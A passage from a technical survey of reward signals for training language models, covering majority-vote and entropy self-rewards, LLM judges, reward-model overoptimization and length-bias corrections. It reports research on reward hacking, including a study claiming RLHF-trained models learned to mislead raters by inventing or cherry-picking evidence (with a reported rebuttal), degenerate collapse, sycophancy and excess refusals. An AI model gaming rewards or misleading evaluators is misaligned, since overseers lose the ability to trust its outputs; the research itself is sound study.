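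Zuo and colleagues point out that a wrong label can still produce correct rewards. If three of ten responses agree on a wrong answer, six give other wrong answers that all differ, and one is right, the vote picks a wrong label, but those six responses correctly get no reward. On a set of competition problems, the Qwen model's votes were initially right only 37% of the time, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. That is only about five percentage points better than a grader that rejected every answer. Because the model initially answered only about 13% of the problems correctly, such a grader would have been right about 87% of the time, but it would have given the model nothing to learn from.

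Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, give a better explanation of why training on majority votes can help even when the majority is wrong. Training combines the updates from many questions and applies them to the same parameters, so a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. In the first batch for one Qwen model, the majority was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. The effect of wrong labels depends on whether the errors on different questions push the model in the same direction.

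Wilson and colleagues split the update from voting into a part that points the same way as the update from correct labels and a part at right angles to it, which they call misdirection. Let B be the number of questions in a batch and ε the share with a wrong majority. If a wrong vote changes a question's update by about as much as the size of a correct update, the relative size of the misdirection is

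√{ε · [1 + (εB − 1)ρ(errors)] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ(correct)]}

Each ρ measures how closely the updates from different questions align. Suppose 40% of the votes are wrong and ρ(correct) is 0.02, close to a measured value. With 256 questions, the misdirection is 26% of the size of the correct update if the errors are unrelated, and 45% if they align as closely as the correct updates do. With 10,000 questions, these figures fall to 4% and 40%, so a larger batch helps much more when the errors are unrelated.

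The researchers measured the updates that five models would receive on mathematics problems, and found the errors from voting about as unrelated as those from random rewards. Reversing up to 30% of correct rewards at random preserved the direction of the update, but reversing the same share by a common rule, which targeted the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones, destroyed it. Random and systematic labelling errors differ in the same way. Training on correct labels still gave better final results, and Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail where the same misconception affects many questions.

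### Rewarding low uncertainty

Voting needs answers that a program can compare, which rules out most essays and poems. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, instead reward a model for being sure of each word as it writes. This is the probability that the model assigns to its words, not the confidence it states. Their method, RENT, uses the reward

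−(average over the response of H), where H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Here p(v) is the probability of each possible next token, and H is the entropy, which is zero when the model is certain. Intuitor, a similar method, rewards the KL divergence from a uniform distribution to the model's own. The difference matters when the model is already nearly certain. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the probability of the more likely one rises from 99% to 99.99%. RENT's reward rises by 0.05 and Intuitor's by 2.3. RENT's reward can never exceed zero, while Intuitor's keeps growing as the other token becomes less likely.

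Prabhudesai and colleagues compared several rewards on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table shows the average accuracy on five benchmarks in mathematics and science.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 50.2% |
| Random | 52.8% |
| Correct answer format only | 52.8% |
| Intuitor | 55.5% |
| Majority vote | 55.9% |
| RENT | 57.7% |

Rewards unrelated to whether an answer was right therefore achieved about a third of RENT's gain. RENT's lead over voting comes from one benchmark of 30 problems, and without that benchmark the two methods are practically tied. RENT also beat the format reward on most benchmarks for Llama and Mistral models, so its advantage over that reward isn't confined to Qwen.

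### Early gains and later collapse

A model can earn these rewards without giving better answers. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small Qwen model trained by majority vote on science questions. On a question about preparing a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated that 68.4 grams of sugar were needed, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 when asked for the maximum speed of a wheel. All its responses agreed, so each earned the full reward.

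*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that three self-rewarding methods collapsed on both mathematics datasets it used. Accuracy under majority voting rose briefly, then fell to almost zero. Under the entropy reward, the model repeated a few tokens until it reached the length limit. This repetition scores well because each next token is easy to predict.

In a broader comparison, *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found the same rise and fall with every tested reward based on the model's own votes or certainty. The starting model largely determined when training failed, though the choice of method affected how it failed. He, Zuo and colleagues argue that these rewards make a model more likely to give the answers it already favours, which helps if those answers tend to be right. The number of training steps before collapse also helped predict how much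 a model would gain from training with correct answers.

The results of Zuo and colleagues are consistent with this. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters gained 45 points on the easiest fifth of one benchmark's difficulty scale and 17 on the hardest, although it started at similar levels on both, 26% and 22%. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) states that progress continues only if the majority vote is more accurate than the model's single answers at every stage. A model that always answers 0 no longer meets this condition, because its majority vote is the same as each single answer.

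He and colleagues report that small datasets are safer and avoided collapse even when the model initially preferred a wrong answer to every question. This is hard to reconcile with Wilson and colleagues' prediction that errors accumulate when training repeats the same questions. With only a few questions, the model's responses to each one may soon agree. Those responses would then receive equal rewards, so training would stop changing the model before it found a single answer that earns a reward on every question.

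Another remedy is to take the votes from a different model. Yang and colleagues trained pairs of models, rewarding each for matching the other's majority answer. Accuracy stayed stable over a long training run, while training with ordinary majority voting collapsed. The models improved by 3.0% to 7.9% on average across seven benchmarks. Paired models from different families shared fewer mistakes than those from the same family. But two models trained on similar text can still make the same mistake, and then neither corrects the other.

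### Judges with and without a reference answer

The same limit appears when a language model judges other models' responses. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as judges on 160 questions that finance professionals wrote with reference answers, plus 40 questions in mathematics and reasoning. Experts marked 1,200 responses right or wrong. The judges then had to pick the correct response from pairs with one right and one wrong. They did this without a reference, with their own answer as the reference, and with a person's answer as the reference. The judges had also answered every question themselves, so the results could be separated by whether each judge got the question right. The table shows agreement with the experts beyond chance (kappa).

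| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | Right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | Wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

On questions that Phi-4 couldn't answer, its judgments were no better than chance. A human reference restored most of the agreement, so any extra difficulty in judging those questions can't be the main reason. Using the judge's own answer as the reference helped when that answer was right, but a wrong answer usually had no effect or made the judgments worse by leading the judge to prefer responses with the same mistake.

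These judges are old, and newer models could answer more of the questions, but that would only reduce the number of questions in the "wrong" rows. The reference doesn't have to come from a person, since GPT-4o answers that experts had confirmed worked almost as well. Checking matters because 15 of the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for an existing benchmark were wrong or had faulty reasoning. Even a correct reference doesn't fully remove the influence of the judge's own knowledge, and *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes failures that stem from it.

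### Coherence as evidence of truth

The argument for trusting agreement is that a question usually has many wrong answers and only one right one. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, and its other answers are spread evenly over 70 wrong ones. Two independent responses will both be right 9% of the time and give the same wrong answer 0.7% of the time, so when they agree, they are right about 93% of the time.

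Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, extend this kind of reasoning from one question to a whole set. They define coherence as the logarithm of the joint probability that a model gives to all its answers, with each answer conditioned on those before it. If the model gives each label for the claim about honesty a 50% chance, and then gives the matching label for the claim about correct code a 90% chance, each matching pair of labels has a probability of 45% and each mixed pair 5%. An ideal code based on these probabilities uses 1.2 bits for a matching pair and 4.3 for a mixed pair. The most coherent answers are therefore those with the shortest description, and learning theorists have long favoured short descriptions because they are less likely to fit the data by luck.

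The theory gives a lower bound on accuracy for all questions:

(accuracy on labelled questions) − √[(2 × bits + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

N is the number of questions with correct labels, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. With 10,000 labels, 95% accuracy on them and δ = 0.05, a set of answers that takes 300 bits is right at least 78% of the time, and one that takes 1,000 bits is right at least 63% of the time. With only 100 labels, the penalty is greater than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Qiu and colleagues prove that the best bound comes from the model that most closely approximates the source of the correct answers, and argue that a pretrained model is the best approximation available. For training without any labels, as in ICM, they offer only a conjecture.

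The main objection is that a shared misconception is coherent too. In the example with two responses, suppose that 30% of answers are right, 40% reflect a popular misconception, and the other 30% are spread over 30 other wrong answers. Two responses now agree on the misconception 16% of the time and on the right answer only 9% of the time, so when they agree, they are right about 36% of the time. Whole sets of answers can be wrong in the same way. Someone who believes that heavier objects always fall faster can answer a hundred questions about falling objects without contradiction, and each answer helps to predict the others. If most of the training text shared that belief, the wrong answers would also have the shorter description.

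Philosophers have a related worry about reflective equilibrium, the process of adjusting general principles and particular judgments until they fit together. If every belief rests on the others, the support may be circular. Qiu and colleagues raise this concern about ICM, which predicts each label from all the others.

TruthfulQA offers some evidence against the objection, because its questions target common misconceptions and ICM's labels still led to 90.9% accuracy. So a popular mistake doesn't always produce the most coherent labels, perhaps because the text that contains it also contains corrections. The result is less reassuring for mistakes nobody has noticed, since no text corrects them.

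Checking some of a model's labels against correct ones could reveal a shared mistake, but the model's own judgments can't replace many of those correct labels. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no statistical correction can reduce the number of correct labels needed by more than half. For example, an evaluation that requires 1,000 correct labels without the judge would still require at least 500 with it.

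## What happens when a policy is trained against the reward model

Most of the tests described so far used responses collected in advance. During training, a policy generates its own responses and shifts towards those that the reward model overrates, even if they were rare at the start.

### How a rare error can take over

Suppose one response in a thousand contains a trick that makes it worthless but raises its score 3 points above all the others, which score the same. In an audit of random pairs, such responses appear in only 0.2% of pairs, so the error lowers accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, given in the first section, multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(score/β). The trick's share of the trained policy's responses is then

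0.001 · e^(3/β) / [0.001 · e^(3/β) + 0.999]

The trained policy uses the trick 2% of the time when β is 1, 29% when β is 0.5 and 99.4% when β is 0.25. Best-of-n selection, which generates n responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, has the same weakness. The response it keeps uses the trick 1.6% of the time when n is 16 and 63% when n is 1,000.

A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set still partly predicts how training against it will go. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) review the evidence in *Reward Bias Substitution*. The most systematic test they know of is in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2025), where researchers trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise and optimized a policy against each. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-n selection and 0.61 with those of reinforcement learning. But reward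 models with similar accuracy led to substantially different results.

### The rise and fall of true reward

Measuring this effect with human raters would take many labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, most of which they used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each small model and scored the results with the gold model.

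As optimization continued, the small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gold score:

- a·d − b·d² for best-of-n selection
- a·d − b·d·log d for reinforcement learning.

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 for the best of 1,000. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to the best of 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to the best of 60,000. According to the formulas, the gain falls to zero when the KL divergence reaches 4 times its value at the peak for best-of-n selection, and about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

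Larger reward models and more comparisons generally led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. Going through the same data four times didn't help, but four times as many comparisons did. A larger policy gained less from training than a smaller one, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

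The fall in quality must come from something other than ordinary random error, such as rare but very large errors or a feature that stops being useful outside the training range. Suppose a score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with the same variance. A response that scores 4 points above average then has an expected quality 2 points above average, and one that scores 8 points above has an expected quality 4 points above. With this kind of error, expected quality rises half as much as the score and never falls.

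The gold model also defines what counts as good. If it learned to favour long answers from the human labels it was trained on, the experiment treats long answers as better. The curves therefore show how far the small models depart from the gold model, but not any mistakes that the small and gold models share with human raters.

Later work found the same pattern without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

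### How much more data helps

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with newer models and asked how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, M. They prove that, in a simplified setting, the gain in true reward is at most

σ · √(2 · min[K, log(1 + 2pM)])

Here σ is the standard deviation of true reward across responses, K is the allowed KL divergence, and p is the share of all responses relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1, raising M from 600 to 300,000 lifts the limit set by the data from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. At 300,000 comparisons, allowing a KL divergence above 13.3 can't raise the limit, though the bound doesn't predict that quality will fall beyond that point.

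In the experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled the comparisons used to train reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The researchers measured the highest gold score that best-of-n selection reached on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses per prompt. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak score, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain for that model, but the returns clearly diminish as M grows. The pattern persisted when random noise changed a third of the labels.

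This close fit is surprising because, in the theory, we learn nothing from a comparison about responses outside the dataset, whereas a real reward model generalizes from features that responses share. Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted responses from the starting model. They did not train a policy, which could produce responses the starting model would almost never write.

### Approval without correctness

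If the errors come from the raters, a policy could learn to write answers that they wrongly approve. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using reading-comprehension questions and programming problems with known answers. They trained models with RLHF and gave raters 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. The training increased the share of answers that raters approved but barely changed the share that were correct.

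Wen, Zhong and colleagues also did a comparison using only the problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it solved could not affect the result. On these problems, training raised the rate at which raters approved wrong answers by 24.1% for the reading questions and 18.3% for programming. According to Lamparth and colleagues' summary, the models had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence, and to write less readable code that passed the raters' own tests.

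In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the code behind these findings. They say the bugs made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. When they fixed the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. The figures are therefore poor evidence of what ordinary RLHF does. But Hosking and colleagues found that raters miss more errors in assertive answers, so the incentive to mislead still exists.

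Lamparth and colleagues describe a related experiment with a language-model grader, in which Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a policy against a weak grader that checked responses against rubrics. During training, the share of newly credited criteria that a panel of stronger judges rejected rose from 39% to 65%. Judges who did not use the rubrics rated the trained policy above the starting model for completeness, but below it for factual correctness and overall quality. This comparison comes from a single training run.

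### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

When developers find a bias, they may try to remove it and train again. Lamparth and colleagues argue that this can shift the policy towards another feature that the reward model overvalues. They call this shift "reward bias substitution".

To test this, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the reward models in the audits by Fein and colleagues. The prompts came from UltraFeedback. The reward was

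reward model's score − λ · (number of tokens) / 100

Training used λ values of 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each. Each policy then answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA that required a written answer and a stated probability of being right.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
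| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Trivia accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Right answer stated more confidently than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

The last row gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% would mean that confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Training without a length penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy almost unchanged, so the penalty must have caused the damage. At λ = 8, the changes in length, trivia accuracy and both measures of confidence were statistically significant. At λ = 4, only the change in length was clearly significant.

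The gap between the policy's stated confidence and its trivia accuracy grew from 24 to 43 percentage points, mostly because accuracy fell by 15 points. Confidence rose by 4. The size of the drop in accuracy is uncertain, since the 95% interval for trivia accuracy at λ = 8 is 29% to 52%.

Lamparth and colleagues explain the result by noting that hedges add words, so a length penalty encourages a policy to drop them. Reward models also already tend to score confident answers more highly. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test whether the preference for confidence drove the change. That would require checking whether the reward model scores confident responses from these policies more highly than less confident ones of the same length. The chat prompts used in training probably rarely asked for a numerical probability, so the confidence measured on trivia questions may not be what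 the reward model was scoring. The experiment also covers only one policy, one reward model and one training dataset.

An earlier experiment suggests a different side effect, excessive refusals. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried the same kind of penalty on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-4's ratings of the policies still declined late in training, and the researchers attributed the decline to these refusals. They gave examples but did not measure whether refusals were more common than without the penalty.

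A length penalty might also make the policy agree with users more often. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. In their own training runs, however, a length penalty did not significantly change how often the policy gave up an answer when a user questioned it.

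### Two length corrections under best-of-64 selection

Lamparth and colleagues also tested two published corrections that change the reward model's scores. Post-hoc reward calibration, by Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), fits a curve that predicts the score from length, then subtracts the prediction. The other method removes an internal direction for verbosity, as Fein and colleagues did in their audits. Lamparth and Fein worked on both the audits and this paper, so they were partly testing their own method.

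Calibration can fail because prompts differ in how long their answers should be. Suppose one prompt has responses of 50 and 60 words with scores of 1.0 and 1.1, and another has responses of 250 and 260 words with scores of 5.0 and 5.1. A line fitted to all four points rises by about 0.02 per word, but within each prompt the score rises by only 0.01 per word. Subtracting the line removes the overall correlation, but the shorter response then scores 0.1 higher on each prompt. Best-of-n selection only compares responses to the same prompt, so it will favour the shorter ones.

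The researchers generated 64 responses to each of 512 general prompts and had five reward models choose the best. Calibration cut the average size of the overall correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04, but the average size within prompts rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. The table shows the correlation within prompts. It also shows how often a language-model judge preferred the response chosen with a correction to the one chosen without it, after adjusting for length.

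| Reward model | Correlation before | After calibration | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.17 | 0.05 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | −0.06 | −0.10 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.13 | −0.07 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.07 | −0.14 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.09 | −0.23 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Removing the direction helped four of the five reward models but made the Allen Institute's model worse, even though it weakened that model's correlation with length. Less dependence on length therefore doesn't guarantee better choices. On grade-school math problems, calibration reduced the accuracy of the same model's choices from 71.5% to 67.9%.

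Most of the differences are small, and the researchers used one standard calibration setting without tuning it to each reward model. Huang and colleagues had reported better results in their own tests, including win-rate gains of about 7 to 9.5 percentage points for policies trained with DPO on calibrated scores. Still, a developer who checked only the overall correlation would have considered calibration a success for all five models.

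### Why an audit can't certify a correction

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no measurement on the audit distribution can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the audit includes the true reward of every response.

The proof uses a simple example in which each response has a length, a confidence and a quality. The true reward is quality alone, but the learned score is length + confidence + quality. The correction removes length from the score. In the audit, the three features are independent standard normal variables.

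The starting policy's responses have the same averages and variances, but length may correlate with the other features. For normal distributions, training with a KL penalty shifts the average of each feature by

(sum of its covariances with the features in the score) / β

Suppose β = 1, length has a correlation of 0.5 with quality, and confidence is uncorrelated with quality. Before the correction, training raises average quality by 0.5 + 0 + 1 = 1.5. After it, length no longer contributes, so average quality rises by only 1, which is 0.5 less. In general, the correction subtracts the correlation between length and quality from average quality, and the correlation between length and confidence from average confidence.

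| Length–confidence correlation | Length–quality correlation | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The four rows differ only in the starting policy. The audit responses, learned score, correction and true reward are the same in every row, so any statistic computed from them, including accuracy, is also the same. Adding more audit responses of the same kind wouldn't change this.

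The label "bias substitution" applies whenever quality fails to improve and some other spurious feature rises or falls. In the table's example, average confidence falls. If the correlation between length and confidence were −0.5 instead, confidence would rise by 0.5, as in the story about hedges, and the proof would still hold.

The result assumes that the audit responses come from a source other than the starting policy. If they come from that policy and β is known, a developer can weight each one by e^(score/β) to estimate what training would produce. The estimate becomes unreliable once training favours responses that the starting policy rarely writes. The proof shows that misleading cases exist but not how common they are, so it is compatible with the correlations of 0.61 and 0.75 between benchmark accuracy and results after optimization. Those correlations make audits useful for screening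 reward models but not for certifying a correction.

### What published corrections measured

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference learning. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these comes from the best-of-64 tests above. Another twelve reported better results from the optimized policy but did not track enough other features to rule out a side effect. The remaining thirteen did not measure how the correction itself affected the quality of a policy's responses. None of the 30 measured the policy's stated confidence.

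The standard is strict because almost any change to a reward model will slightly shift some other feature. Lamparth and colleagues allow for changes within the measurement error, but a harmless shift can still prevent a method from counting as a clean success. So although none of the 30 provided enough evidence, they may not all have failed.

They recommend that anyone proposing a correction should:

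- optimize against the corrected reward model, by best-of-n selection or a short training run, and measure the quality of the results
- report changes in length, stated confidence and sycophancy, not just in the feature the correction targets
- repeat the test with at least two starting policies from different model families
- report how much the correction changes the spread of the scores, because a smaller spread acts like a stronger KL penalty
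- try partial corrections if quality falls, to find out whether the full correction was simply too large.

A companion theorem shows that measuring true quality and the other spurious features on optimized policies, before and after the correction, is enough to identify the outcome. This follows almost directly from how the paper defines the outcomes. True quality is hard to measure in practice. Trivia questions have known answers, but open-ended requests require a judge, and a judge with the same biases as the reward model would miss the same failures. The list of spurious features is also never complete, so a test can only rule out side effects on the features it includes.

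### Making the score harder to exploit

Other methods try to make a reward model more robust without targeting one bias. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) combined several reward models, so that a response had to score well with all or most of them. In best-of-n selection, a language-model judge preferred the responses chosen by the combined models to those chosen by a single reward model. But the combined models still made errors that all the individual models shared, such as overrating long summaries.

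Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, focus on extreme scores. An explicit reward model computes a score by multiplying its internal representation of a response by learned weights, so doubling every number in the representation doubles the score. Since a wider gap between the two scores in a pair lowers the loss, training can make some representations much larger than others. They identify this uneven growth as the main reason reward models do worse on unfamiliar inputs.

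Their remedy adds a penalty to the loss when the scores in a training batch don't add up to zero. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't change when a constant is added to every score, so the penalty doesn't prevent the model from fitting the comparisons. The penalty doesn't strictly rule out extreme scores, because a score of 50 could still cancel one of −50. The argument for using it therefore relies on experiments.

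Like Gao and colleagues, they used a gold reward model to test the method on new responses to familiar prompts, on new prompts, on responses from models absent from the training data, and on responses from such models to new prompts. The penalty improved robustness in all four tests. With an 8-billion-parameter reward model and high-quality data, it improved results on difficult comparisons by more than 5%. A policy trained against such a model wrote responses 40% shorter, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose by 7%.

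The method addresses errors on unfamiliar responses, including the very high scores that optimization tends to find. It can't correct a bias that is consistent across the labels, because a reward model with moderate, well-centred scores can still favour confident or persuasive answers. The shorter responses are encouraging because the win rate also rose. However, the length penalty in the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues also shortened responses, and its harm appeared only on questions with known answers.
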